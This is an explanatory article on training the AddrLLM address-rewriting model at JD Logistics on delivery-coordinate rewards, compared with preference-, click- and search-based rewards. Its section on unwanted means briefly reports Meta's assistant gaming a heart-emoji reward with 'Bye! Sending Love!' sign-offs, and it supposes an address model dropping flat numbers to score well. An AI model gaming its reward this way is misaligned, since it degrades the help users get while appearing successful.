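# Aligning a Language Model to a Logistics Outcome: Address Rewriting and Package Re-routing

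## Why parcels get re-routed and where a language model comes in

Address rewriting corrects a customer's delivery address into a standard form that software can place on a map. Logistics companies need it because customers type addresses however they like, and a parcel with a badly written address may go to the wrong depot. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can do the rewriting, but someone has to decide what to train it towards. Chatbot developers commonly train on people's judgements of which answer is better, which is called preference alignment. A delivery company can also use the position that a courier's device reports when the courier hands over the parcel. Training on a score computed from a measured outcome like this is called objective alignment.

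*AddrLLM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model tried by JD Logistics, one of the world's largest logistics companies. The model rewrites faulty Chinese addresses before the company's dispatch software uses them, and it learned part of this task from 4 million delivery records.

### From a typed address to a courier

Yang and colleagues give the standard address of JD's head office, in English, as "Building 2, JD Headquarters, No. 11 Ke Chuang Street, Daxing District, Beijing". A Chinese customer would type it from the largest unit to the smallest, without spaces. In *Toward building next-generation Geocoding systems*, Yin, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) count both features among the difficulties for software, which has to work out where the district ends and the street begins before it can look anything up. Yang and colleagues use a hierarchy of six levels. The first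 three are province, city and district. The fourth covers townships, residential areas and roads, the fifth covers house numbers, buildings and named places such as hotels, and the sixth goes down to the floor and room.

Chinese parcels often lack a postcode that the software could check against the written address. Wang (2022), in *Technology Powers JD Logistics' Fast Service during Singles' Day Grand Promotion*, a post on JD's corporate blog, notes that senders do not always need postal codes, especially for e-commerce. The software therefore relies almost entirely on the text of the address.

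The text goes first to a geocoder, which turns an address into map coordinates. *FastAddr* (Hong, Yang and colleagues) describes the usual design. The operator keeps a large database, with perhaps more than 100 million addresses and their coordinates, and the system looks up the typed address in it. If there is no match, a second stage looks for similar addresses and proposes a likely position. Reverse geocoding turns coordinates into an address. Dispatching a parcel does not require it, but AddrLLM's training does, because a delivery record contains the position of the handover but no corrected address.

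JD still dispatches parcels with its own address and geocoding system, which predates the language model. The coordinates it returns determine the delivery station, the local depot whose couriers serve a fixed area. Chinese express companies commonly write this kind of routing decision as a three-level code for the sorting centre, the local outlet and the courier. A model from Cainiao, Alibaba's logistics arm, predicts the code with 98 to 99 per cent accuracy, according to *Cainiao Enhances the Parcel Sorting Efficiency Through AI-Generated Delivery Zone Codes*. In *CoAlign*, Xie, Hong and colleagues (2025) describe small delivery zones built from neighbourhoods and clusters of streets. They ran their tool for redrawing these zones at more than 5,000 delivery stations of one large company.

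Once the parcel reaches the right station, the coordinates hardly matter. Couriers there work from the text of the address, as Yang and colleagues point out, and can usually find a door that the geocoder placed on the wrong side of the block. So the geocoder only has to place the address inside the right station's area. An error of 400 metres within that area does no harm, but an error of 50 metres can put the parcel on the wrong truck if it crosses a boundary.

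### How a faulty address sends a parcel astray

Geocoders fail in two ways, and only the first, returning no location, is easy to notice. In *MESSY STREETS*, Gaere and von Wangenheim (2026) sent twelve geocoders 1,000 addresses copied verbatim from web pages. The open-source geocoder Nominatim returned a location for only 68.2 per cent of them. Its search requires every word of the query to match, so one unknown word makes the whole search fail. A valid address in Doncaster failed this way because its last word was the German name for Great Britain.

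The other failure is a wrong location returned as if it were correct. Google Maps returned a location for every address in the same test, but 11.7 per cent of those locations fell outside the map cell of roughly 1.2 by 0.6 kilometres that contained the reference location. North American and European addresses make up 92 per cent of the benchmark, so these rates do not carry over to China. The difference between missing and wrong answers still matters there, because a missing answer alerts the operator, while a wrong one goes straight through to dispatch. According to Yin and colleagues, a wrong answer can arise when a commercial geocoder cannot find the exact address and instead returns a larger unit, such as the area of a postcode or a city. A parcel dispatched on such an answer arrives at a station that does not serve the customer's street and needs an extra transfer to the one that does,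 which JD counts as re-routing.

Yang and colleagues went through 10,000 faulty addresses by hand and sorted the errors into five types. They illustrate each type with an altered version of the head-office address.

| Type of error | Share | Change to the standard address |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant words | 27.9% | "(Previous China Mobile Station)" added at the end |
| Nested address | 23.2% | "Xuanwu District, Nanjing" added after "Beijing" |
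| Missing administrative region | 21.3% | "Daxing District" left out |
| Alias | 14.6% | "JDH" in place of "JD Headquarters" |
| Misspelling | 13.1% | "DJ" in place of "JD" |

The shares add up to 100.1 per cent because of rounding. They describe this sample of faulty addresses and don't measure how often customers make mistakes. Yang and colleagues also say they could not establish the true mix of errors in real traffic, so the ranking deserves some caution.

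The repairs require different abilities. To remove irrelevant words, the software must first identify them, and a former occupant's name looks much like a current occupant's. Adding a missing district requires information about where the street is. Aliases are even harder for software that relies on spelling alone, because it can't derive the full name from the letters "JDH" unless it has processed the abbreviation before.

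Nested addresses are unusual because customers usually write them on purpose. The example in the table names both Nanjing and Beijing, which are some 900 kilometres apart. Yang and colleagues report that people often write such addresses to get a discount that a shop offers only in one region. iTiger's *JD.com Delivers First Online Subsidy Order in Xinjiang* describes one such offer, a subsidy on JD's shopping app that applies only to deliveries within Xinjiang, although nothing connects it with nested addresses. The trick presumably works because the shop's software finds the qualifying region somewhere in the text, while a human reader can still tell where the parcel should go. A geocoder has no record that matches the combination, so its result becomes unreliable. A reader who knows that the street and building are in Beijing can discard Nanjing, and rewriting the address this way avoids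 the extra transfer.

Rewriting cannot repair some addresses, because it cannot supply a street that the customer never gave. Hong and colleagues use "abnormal address" for an address with so little detail that even a courier could not find the place. Their example consists of a province, a city and a request to leave the parcel by the door. They found such addresses in 1.5 per cent of a random sample of 100,000 from an e-commerce platform. Some came from carelessness or from new developments that were not yet on the maps, and others from fraud, including fake orders that sellers place to raise their sales rankings. Yang and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any address that software cannot parse into the standard hierarchy, including many that a courier would understand. This broader sense is the relevant one for re-routing, where an error in the address keeps the software from matching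 it to the right place.

This also happens outside China. *An Address Intelligence Framework for E-commerce Deliveries*, an Amazon study by Swamy, Gulati and colleagues, describes customers in India who do not know their own full address, have limited English or are new to smartphones. One example is "Adobetower prestge platinatechpark outerring road", where the missing spaces matter more than the one misspelt word. The study too mentions customers who obscure an address on purpose, here to file several fraudulent claims.

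### What the mistakes cost

JD Logistics re-routes around 25,000 parcels a day because of abnormal addresses, and Yang and colleagues put the resulting loss at more than $2 million a year. With about 9.1 million re-routings a year, each one costs roughly 22 cents, or somewhat more, since $2 million is a lower bound. That is small enough to suggest that the estimate covers little beyond extra sorting and transport. Including late deliveries and annoyed customers would probably raise it, but Yang and colleagues give no breakdown.

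Hong and colleagues report that a large, unnamed e-commerce logistics platform lost $3 million to abnormal addresses in 2021. The two totals are of the same order, but they are based on different definitions of an abnormal address, and the second covers delivery waste in general, so the difference between them does not show a trend.

If a company counts only the 22 cents saved by avoiding a transfer, it has no reason to spend more than that on correcting an address. It also pays to run the model on addresses that the model fails to correct. Large language models are expensive to run compared with other address software, so to save money, the model has to be small or run only on the addresses that need it.

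### What a language model adds, and how training shapes it

Earlier address rewriters treated the task as a kind of translation, from a faulty address into a good one. In Yang and colleagues' account, some handled only particular faults, such as misspellings and aliases, and some needed retraining whenever new addresses entered the database, which happens constantly in this industry. The first limitation is severe if the hand count is roughly right, because misspellings and aliases make up only 27.7 per cent of the faulty addresses.

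A language model is a program that continues text. It divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The program selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. For an input x and an output y made up of n tokens, the probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities at each step:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x)

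These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, often billions of adjustable numbers, which developers first set by training the model on a large body of text. That text includes many addresses, but the training rarely requires the model to learn which district contains which street. Yang and colleagues found that general-purpose models lacked the knowledge for this task.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further on pairs of inputs and correct outputs, adjusting its parameters to make each correct output more probable given its input. A pair might be the address with "DJ Headquarters" and the same address with "JD Headquarters". The method is dependable, but someone has to know the correct output for every example.

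Reinforcement learning can train a model without correct answers, as long as there is some way to score the model's outputs. The model produces an output, a scoring procedure assigns it a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes outputs with better-than-expected rewards more likely. For instance, a rewritten address that geocodes to a point near the place of delivery might earn a high reward, even if nobody wrote down the correct address.

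Developers cannot directly compute whether an answer is helpful or polite, so they often collect human ratings and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The main model then trains on those predictions, including the mistaken ones. Yang and colleagues object to the extra work and possible bias, so they compute their reward from delivery coordinates and JD's own location service instead of training a reward model.

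Whatever the source of the reward, a model can drift towards strange outputs that happen to score well. A penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, limits this drift. The divergence is zero when the model in training assigns the same probabilities as the model it started from, and it grows as the two move apart. The training procedure multiplies the divergence by a chosen weight and subtracts the result from the reward, so a large change in behaviour is worthwhile only if it raises the reward by more than the penalty.

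### AddrLLM in outline

Researchers at JD Logistics, Rutgers University, Peking University and Lehigh University developed AddrLLM. It sits between the customer's typed address and the geocoder, leaving the rest of the dispatch process unchanged. The main version starts from Baichuan-7B, a general-purpose model that performs well in Chinese, and has three parts. Supervised fine-tuning on 60 million examples trains the model to split an address into its components, fill in missing regions and rewrite faults. Objective alignment then uses reinforcement learning to favour rewrites that match where couriers delivered the parcels. The third part retrieves addresses that are probably nearby from JD's database and adds them to the model's input. The output is a single address, which is the original if the model finds nothing to correct. Yang and colleagues report that, in live use, the system corrected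 over 40 per cent of the abnormal addresses it received.

With retrieval, JD can cover a new housing estate by adding its addresses to the database, without retraining the model. An ordinary text search would work poorly because it looks for similar wording, and two streets with the same name in different cities have nearly identical wording. Yang and colleagues therefore trained their search component on 200 million pairs of addresses and coordinates. By learning to predict the coordinates from the text, it learned to represent each address as a list of 768 numbers that is close to the lists for geographically nearby addresses. For each query, the component passes the ten closest addresses to the language model. If the query is missing its district, these addresses may well include the district's name.

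The fine-tuning data lack correct addresses for the parcels that went astray, and retrieval does not fill this gap. Of the 20 million rewriting examples, 15 million pair a customer's address with the version that JD's existing location service produced, and the other 5 million come from customers who accepted an address that the shopping site recommended. The two addresses are identical in 77.8 per cent of all pairs, which teaches the model when to leave an address alone, and only about 4.4 million pairs contain a change. A model that imitates the existing service learns to fix the addresses that the service can fix. The service could not fix the addresses of the parcels that still went astray, but JD did have the coordinates where couriers eventually handed those parcels over.

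## Choosing the target: a measured outcome instead of human preference

AddrLLM needs a score for each rewrite to learn from where couriers delivered misrouted parcels. Language model developers get their scores from four main sources.

| Source of the score | Who or what judges | Cost | Noise and delay | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preference labels | Annotators who compare two outputs | Wages for every label | Annotators disagree, and collecting labels takes days or weeks | Whatever happens after someone uses the output |
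| Checkable answers | A program that tests the answer | Little per check, but someone must supply problems with known answers or tests | Almost none | Everything outside the test, such as clarity |
| Reward model fitted to business data | Customers, through clicks or reactions, which a second model learns to predict | Live traffic, plus training the second model | Single clicks are very noisy and take hours or weeks to add up | Customers' reasons, and anything after the click |
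| Reward computed from operational records | A logged event, which existing software compares with the output | No labels, but the software must run for every output | Errors in the log, and a wait until the event happens | Anything missing from the log |

### Annotators, and programs that check answers

To collect preference labels, a developer shows an annotator two outputs for the same input and asks which is better. A common way to turn these choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

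P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))))

where r is the score of an output. Equal scores give each output a 50 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of one point gives the better output 73 per cent. A reward model learns to assign the scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

Annotators comparing two repairs of a faulty address can say which looks more complete, but they see only the text and don't know which one leads to the customer's door. They also follow the developer's guidelines, and *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) argues that such judgements may not match users' priorities.

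In mathematics and programming, software can check a model's output by comparing an answer with the known result or running code against tests. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) notes that training on rewards from such checks has led to marked improvements in reasoning. Address rewriting can be checked in almost the same way. If JD had the correct address for every record, a program could compare it with the rewrite. With only coordinates, the check is looser because all the flats in a building have nearly the same position, so a rewrite with the wrong flat number can pass.

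### JD's case for using its own records

Yang and colleagues object to using human annotators because the labels are biased and cost too much at the scale of JD's data. A trained reward model needs fewer labels, but its scores are hard to interpret.

JD trained on 4 million delivery records and went through them four times, which means scoring about 16 million rewrites. An annotator who spent ten seconds on each would need about 44,000 hours, or more than twenty years of full-time work. In practice, developers label a sample and train a reward model on it, so the second objection applies.

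JD's alternative also takes a lot of computing time. The alignment step processed 13 samples a second and took 344 hours, compared with 257 hours for a single pass of fine-tuning over fifteen times as many examples. Yang and colleagues describe their reward calculation as fast, but they attribute most of the slowness to it because it runs on CPUs while the language model trains on GPUs.

The objection about interpretation is more convincing. If JD's engineers find a rewrite with a low score, they can look up how far the geocoder placed it from the courier's position. With a trained reward model, they would have only the score and would have to guess the reason for it.

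Yang and colleagues tested AddrLLM with and without the alignment step, but never with a trained reward model in that step, so none of this shows that a reward model would have produced worse addresses.

### When people's judgements are the better choice

Many tasks have no outcome to log. Nobody can measure a short story the way JD measures a delivery, and the value of a research plan may not become clear for years. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) covers creative writing and plans for AI alignment experiments. In its experiments, a stronger language model stood in for the expert and gave written comments as well as a score. Getting an expert to score every output would be impractical, so the method tries to recover most of the benefit from a limited number of expert judgements. For tasks like these, preference data may be the best target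 a developer can get.

Meta's social chatbots are a harder case, because Meta does have outcomes to measure. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The company wants people to chat more, and it logs whether a user replies within ten minutes or reacts with an emoji. Nie and colleagues kept annotators' preferences as the main reward because they found these signals noisy even after extensive filtering, whereas they could control the quality and mix of the annotators' comparisons. Of the behaviour models they tried, they ended up using only two to select training examples. One predicts whether a user will continue the conversation, and the other predicts whether the user will give a thumbs up.

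Seven of the eight models Meta launched raised engagement in week-long live tests. Meta trained the models mainly on human preferences and used engagement to check whether each new one was an improvement. This makes sense when the outcome is too noisy to score a single reply but clear enough when averaged across many users.

### Clicks as a reward

Text that people consider good can still reduce customer engagement. *Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) studied subject lines for emails from Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, which had been using the first few words of each post. Sessions on the site fell by 6.5 per cent when ChatGPT wrote the subject lines instead, and by 2.8 per cent when it had to extract a phrase from the post.

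Zeng and colleagues then fitted a reward model to about 50,000 comparisons from A/B tests, live experiments in which different groups of users get different versions. They left ChatGPT unchanged and used the reward model to choose between ChatGPT's line and the opening words for each email. Sessions rose to 1 per cent above the original level. In one case, the reward model correctly chose a line about a boyfriend who left with the only car over "Good morning neighbors."

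Jiang and colleagues trained the language model itself on clicks. Meta's Text Generation tool suggests variations of an advertiser's text, and the advertiser chooses which to run, up to five texts in total. The tool's earlier models learned to imitate rewritten ads, first from a larger language model and later from human contractors as well. The new model, AdLlama, starts from the later imitation model and is trained to increase the click-through rate, which is clicks divided by the number of times people saw the ad. Jiang and colleagues call the method reinforcement learning with performance feedback.

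The click-through rate also depends on the picture, the audience and the industry, so a high rate does not prove that the text is good. But many advertisers had used another Meta tool to run several texts for one ad with everything else unchanged. Jiang and colleagues took English texts with at least 2,000 views each, paired those from the same ad, and marked the one with the higher click-through rate as preferred. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to the resulting 7 million or so pairs. The formula is the same as for annotators' preferences, but each label is based on whether thousands of people clicked.

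They also tried a pointwise reward model, which predicts the click-through rate of a single text. Ranking matters more than the exact rate when the aim is to write a better version, and this model was worse at ranking similar texts, probably because much of the variation in click-through rates comes from things other than the text. Those influences cancel out in a pair from the same ad.

At Nextdoor, the pointwise model was more accurate than the pairwise one (66.9 per cent against 65.0 per cent). But Zeng and colleagues labelled each subject line as the winner or loser of a comparison for the same post, so even their pointwise model learned from paired data. Using paired data may well matter more than whether the model is pointwise or pairwise.

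AdLlama's reward model identified the better text in only about 57 per cent of unseen pairs, against 50 per cent for guessing. Noisy labels explain part of this. At a click-through rate of around 3 per cent, 2,000 views produce about 60 clicks, and chance typically shifts the measured rate by 0.4 percentage points. If one text's true rate is 0.2 points higher than the other's, its measured rate will still be lower in about a third of such pairs. Texts with more views have cleaner labels, but the effects of small differences in wording remain hard to detect without a lot of traffic.

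After fitting the reward model, Jiang and colleagues trained the language model to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β × KL − α × length(y)

where x is the advertiser's text, y is the suggested variation, and β and α are weights. The KL term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. They added the length penalty because the model tended to write ads that were too long.

Even with the penalties, the text became repetitive or irrelevant after a certain number of training steps, while the reward still rose. Jiang and colleagues chose which version of the model to keep by using a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small round of human labelling to catch faults that the click data had missed.

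### The AdLlama trial

Between 16 February and 25 April 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 advertisers in the United States to AdLlama (17,217) or the later imitation model (17,632). Click-through rates were 6.7 per cent higher with AdLlama (p = 0.0296), a rise from about 3.1 to 3.3 per cent. Jiang and colleagues' standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 13 per cent, so a benefit is likely but its size is very uncertain. A simpler comparison, total clicks divided by total views, gave a larger difference, 3.44 against 3.04 per cent.

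Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 per cent more text variations, about 19.9 each compared with 16.8, but not more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. However, the extra variations could themselves have raised the click-through rate, even if the average text was no better, because Meta's delivery system shows the best-performing variations more often.

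Most advertisers ultimately care about sales. Jiang and colleagues describe the click-through rate as a proxy for the conversion rate, the share of views that lead to a purchase or a similar result. They chose clicks because purchases are rare, which makes the conversion rate much noisier. They do not report whether purchases changed, so it is unclear whether the extra clicks earned advertisers anything.

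A company that chooses a ranking method by clicks alone can miss the one that most increases purchases. *GRADE* (2025) reports a two-week test of product ranking, without a language model, on the marketplace of the Chinese video app Kuaishou. One method raised clicks by 0.73 per cent but conversion by only 0.03 per cent, while another raised clicks by 0.60 per cent and conversion by 1.19 per cent.

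### An older idea: training for the decision

Researchers in optimisation had already worked on training models for the consequences of their outputs. Rodriguez-Diaz, Bansak and Paulson (2025), in *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning*, describe the standard situation. A model predicts something uncertain, such as travel times, and optimisation software uses the prediction to choose an action, such as a route. The usual approach trains the model to predict accurately and ignores the second step. Decision-focused learning trains it on the quality of the resulting decision, which it measures by the regret:

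regret = f(x\*(y), y) − f(x\*(ŷ), y)

Here y stands for the true values and ŷ for the predicted ones, x\* is the action the software chooses for given values, and f is the payoff. The regret is the payoff the user loses by acting on the predicted values instead of the true ones.

In parcel dispatch, the geocoder's coordinates are the prediction and the choice of delivery station is the decision. The 400-metre error inside the right station's area therefore causes no regret, while the 50-metre error across a boundary does. Training on squared distance would instead penalise the 400-metre error 64 times as heavily as the 50-metre one.

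Regret is hard to train on, though. Moving the predicted point by a metre usually changes nothing and occasionally changes the station, so regret has no slope for the usual training methods to follow. Some researchers replace regret with a smoother measure, and others make the optimisation step itself differentiable. Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues point out that both approaches normally run the optimisation software repeatedly during training, which is slow.

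Reinforcement learning doesn't need the gradient of the score, but it has the same speed problem, as JD's rate of 13 samples a second shows. AddrLLM's reward also resembles the smoother measures because it depends largely on distance from the delivery location, not on whether the parcel would reach the right station.

AdLlama has a clearer historical connection to decision-focused learning than AddrLLM does. Jiang and colleagues cite work from that field to support their argument that ranking matters more than exact prediction. Yang and colleagues cite none, so AddrLLM's similarity to that work may be a coincidence.

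Decision-focused learning can also make predictions unrealistic, a known side effect. If a model doubles every predicted travel time, the shortest route stays the same, so regret does not penalize the error. *DFF* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a study with the ride-hailing company Didi, found that such training can shift predictions far from the true values, particularly when data are limited. Its method lets each prediction move only a set percentage away from the original model's prediction. The KL penalty in language-model training serves a similar purpose.

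### Taobao and the phrase "objective alignment"

The system most similar to AddrLLM rewrites search queries at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. It was described by Peng, Li and colleagues (2023) in *Large Language Model based Long-tail Query Rewriting in Taobao Search* and was meant to help shoppers whose unusual wording produced few results. For example, a search for "self-building blind box" finds little because sellers write "DIY blind box". A search query has no single correct rewrite, as *RL-based Query Rewriting with Distilled LLM for online E-Commerce Systems* (2025) also notes, so Peng and colleagues judged each rewrite by the products it retrieved.

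They first fine-tuned a language model on rewrites from Taobao's logs. The model then wrote five rewrites for each of 10,000 queries, and an offline version of the search engine ran them all. Three scores were available for ranking the rewrites:

- Relevance is the share of retrieved products that match the shopper's original query.
- Increment measures how far the rewrite enlarges the set of good products.
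- Hit rate uses relevant products that people bought without going through search, and measures how many of them the search can now find.

In the last stage, training made the higher-ranked rewrites more probable than the lower-ranked ones. Peng and colleagues call this stage "objective alignment".

Their reasons are nearly the same as JD's. Annotation may be poor and a trained reward model may be inaccurate, so they prefer scores from the search engine. Unlike JD, they compared their method with reinforcement learning that used a reward model. When both aimed at increment, the reward-model version scored 75.9 per cent on that measure and theirs scored 198.7 per cent. A model with only basic fine-tuning had scored 109.6 per cent, so using the reward model lowered the score.

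Peng and colleagues blame bias in the reward model. But the reward model may not be the whole explanation, because the two versions also used different training algorithms, and a reward model aimed at hit rate raised increment to 162.8 per cent.

The choice of score mattered even within their own method. Training on increment instead of relevance raised increment from 164.0 to 198.7 per cent but lowered relevance from 62.3 to 57.7 per cent. In a 14-day live test, the system increased the value of sales by 0.40 per cent across all searches and by 2.96 per cent across searches for which it had a rewrite.

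Peng and colleagues still relied on people and trained models. They included 155,662 manual rewrites in the fine-tuning data so that the output would follow human preferences, and their relevance score uses Taobao's own function for matching products to queries. Errors in a company's systems, such as this function, carry over into any reward computed from them.

Yang and colleagues probably took the phrase "objective alignment" from Peng and colleagues' Taobao paper, which appeared the year before. Both teams begin with a stage called multi-instruction supervised fine-tuning and make the same two objections before introducing their alignment step. They also use the same training settings, with one pass at a learning rate of 0.00001 for fine-tuning and four passes at 0.000001 for alignment. However, Yang and colleagues cite the Taobao paper only as an example of query rewriting in e-commerce,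 and Peng and colleagues don't claim to have coined the phrase.

Later authors use the terms loosely. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Matters*, apply the term "objective alignment" to a search system that JD.com has used since August 2025. The system's reward combines search results with click records, but they also discuss training on human feedback under the same heading. *Multi-objective Aligned Bidword Generation Model for E-commerce Search Advertising* (2025) adds advertising revenue to the targets and calls the step "preference alignment". Readers can't tell from a method's name where its reward comes from, so they have to check.

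### Deciding whether an outcome is fit to train on

Han and colleagues trained Meta's AI assistant partly on the heart emojis that users leave on its messages. They recommend choosing a signal that is plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and correlated with users' long-term satisfaction. Experience with ads, searches and parcels suggests somewhat different criteria, which also cover outcomes unrelated to satisfaction.

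1. Can the company measure it for each output? JD can score every rewrite against a recorded position. The daily number of re-routed parcels would be useless as a reward, because it is a single figure for a huge number of addresses. A signal can also be too rare. Users put a heart on only about 0.1 per cent of the assistant's messages, so Han and colleagues had to raise the share of hearts in their training data to 10 per cent.

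2. Can the company attribute it to the output? AdLlama's developers could credit the text because they compared ads that were otherwise identical. JD scores the position that a rewrite leads to, which depends on the rewrite and the geocoder, whereas a re-routing can also result from a sorting mistake. Attribution is hardest when many decisions share one result. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026), an agent runs a simulated store and gets a grade based on the return for the whole quarter, which does not reveal which of its decisions were good.

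3. Does it arrive soon enough? A courier's position is available as soon as the parcel is delivered. Clicks come in fast enough that the system in *AIGQ* (2026), which suggests search queries on Taobao, trains on them every day. Sales of expensive goods take longer, and *SalesLoop* (2026) tested its ranking of sales leads for 160 days. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals such as whether users come back are hard to model from individual answers. They used hearts instead, after finding that a 10-point higher share of hearts on a user's first day went with 8 per cent higher odds of being active in the second week.

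4. Can the model raise it by means that nobody wants? In a live test, the version of Meta's assistant with the most weight on hearts received 28 per cent more of them, but it scored lower on helpfulness. Pushed too far, this training produced a model that kept ending its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!" A sales target could similarly reward pressure on customers. JD's target is harder to exploit, because the model cannot change where the courier delivered the parcel. But it could drop a flat number without moving the address on the map, so someone should read a sample of the highest-scoring rewrites before the company relies on the score.

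## Turning delivery records into a reward

Each of JD's 4 million delivery records pairs the address a customer typed with the coordinates where the parcel was handed over. Yang and colleagues do not say how many of the records came from misrouted parcels, but at 25,000 re-routings a day, misrouted parcels alone would produce 4 million records in 160 days.

The records contain no corrected addresses, but JD could have created targets for supervised fine-tuning by reverse geocoding the handover point. The resulting address may name the wrong building or room, and a model trained on it would learn to replace a customer's correct flat number with a wrong one. A safer target would use the reverse geocoder's address down to the road and the customer's text for the smaller units. Yang and colleagues build reference addresses this way for one of their tests. As training targets, however, these addresses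 would preserve some of the errors that the model should fix. For example, they would copy the misspelling "DJ Headquarters" because it is in the customer's text for the smaller units.

JD avoided the problem by scoring the model's rewrites against the records instead.

### Three scores for each rewrite

In the formulas below, x is the typed address, y is the model's rewrite and c is the delivery coordinates. The reward is a weighted sum of three scores:

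r(x, y, c) = 0.2 × seman(x, y) + 0.2 × revgeo(y, c) + 0.6 × geo(y, c)

The first two scores compare pieces of text. BERT, an older and smaller language model, turns an address into a list of numbers, written f(x) or f(y). Each score is the cosine of the angle between two of these lists, which is 1 for identical addresses and lower for different ones.

seman(x, y) = cos(f(x), f(y))

This score keeps the rewrite close to what the customer wrote. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a customer types "Outlets Store (Eastern door)". Shortening this to "Outlets Store" hardly moves the point on the map, but the courier no longer knows which door to use.

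revgeo(y, c) = cos(f(y), f(reverse(c)))

Here reverse(c) is the address that JD's reverse geocoder returns for the handover point. The rewrite should resemble this address down to the road or residential community, even if the building and room differ. The score is lower for a rewrite that geocodes close to the handover point but has the wrong road name. Because it compares the texts directly, it also provides some training signal when the geocoder cannot place the rewrite.

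The third score depends on k, the distance between the delivery coordinates and the point where JD's geocoder places the rewrite:

- geo(y, c) = 1 if k is under 100 m
- geo(y, c) = 1 − (k − 100) / 1000 if k is at least 100 m but under 1,000 m
- geo(y, c) = 0 if k is 1,000 m or more, or if the geocoder returns no location

The distance penalty is meant to stop the model from writing plausible addresses that would send the parcel to the wrong place. It allows 100 m, so small errors in the courier's position or the geocoder's output are not penalized.

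Any rewrite that lands more than a kilometre away gets a reward of zero, whether it is off by 1.2 km or in another province. A rewrite that the geocoder can't recognise also gets zero, although for dispatch this is the least harmful of the three failures, because a missing location alerts the operator.

### Scoring a nested address

Suppose a customer types the nested version of JD's head-office address, with "Xuanwu District, Nanjing" after "Beijing". The table shows scores for three possible outputs. The similarities and distances are invented. Each cell shows the score, then its contribution to the reward.

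| Output | Similarity to the original | Similarity to the delivery-point address | Distance score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address left unchanged | 1.00 → 0.20 | 0.70 → 0.14 | 0 → 0 | 0.34 |
| Correct rewrite, 60 m off | 0.90 → 0.18 | 0.85 → 0.17 | 1 → 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Neighbouring street, 400 m off | 0.80 → 0.16 | 0.85 → 0.17 | 0.7 → 0.42 | 0.75 |

The unchanged address gets a perfect first score because it is identical to the original, and it receives about a third of the available reward. Removing "Xuanwu District, Nanjing" lowers that score by 0.02 but gains 0.63 on the other two.

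With the same formula, the model learns to leave good addresses alone. If the customer had typed the standard address and the geocoder had placed it 60 m from the handover, returning it unchanged would earn about 0.97. An edit could score higher only by bringing the text closer to the delivery-point address, because the distance score would already be at its maximum.

Distance affects the reward much more than wording does. Past the first 100 m, each additional 100 m lowers the reward by 0.06, as much as a drop of 0.3 in either text similarity. A drop of 0.3 is probably large, since addresses in the same city share many words. If omitting "(Eastern door)" lowers the similarity by 0.04, the reward falls by less than 0.01, which only weakly discourages the omission.

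### The drop at 1,000 metres

The published distance score drops from about 0.1 (1 − 899/1000) at 999 m to 0 at 1,000 m, because the formula divides by 1,000 although the score declines over only 900 m. Dividing by 900 or moving the cut-off to 1,100 m would remove this drop. Dividing by 900 would also lower the score at 400 m from 0.70 to 0.67.

With a weight of 0.6, the drop lowers the reward by 0.06. That one metre reduces the reward as much as 100 m does elsewhere on the slope, which is odd but unlikely to have done much harm. Yang and colleagues do not comment on it, and the printed formula may differ from the code.

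*Vision-Language Reasoning for Geolocalization* (Wu, Fang et al., 2026) uses a similar distance score without the drop. Its model guesses where a photograph was taken, so the distances are much longer. The score falls from 1 to 0.5 over the first 750 km, to 0.2 by 2,500 km and to 0 at 20,000 km, about the greatest distance possible on Earth. Each part of the slope is scaled by its own length, so the score doesn't jump where two parts meet. Unlike AddrLLM's score, it also gives a more distant guess a lower score across the whole range.

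### Changing the weights

Different weights would change the rewards in the example as follows.

| Weights for original text, delivery-point text and distance | Unchanged | Correct rewrite | Neighbouring street |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 (published) | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

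The correct rewrite never ranks below the neighbouring street, because it does at least as well on all three scores. The unchanged address has the best possible score for similarity to the original, so it can move up if similarity gets more weight. If the other two scores share the remaining weight equally, the unchanged address overtakes the neighbouring street at a similarity weight of about 0.68 and the correct rewrite at about 0.85. The published weight is 0.2, far below both.

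Changing the weights affects the gaps between the rewards more than their order. With the published weights, the correct rewrite earns a reward 0.61 higher than the unchanged address. Without the distance score, the rewards for all three outputs are within 0.05 of each other, and a modest KL penalty for changing the model's behaviour could cancel the benefit of a correct rewrite.

Yang and colleagues report no tests with other weights or with any of the three scores removed. When they removed the whole alignment step, the correction rate fell from 43.9 to 21.8 per cent. The reward as a whole therefore appears to work, but this result doesn't show how much the two text scores contribute.

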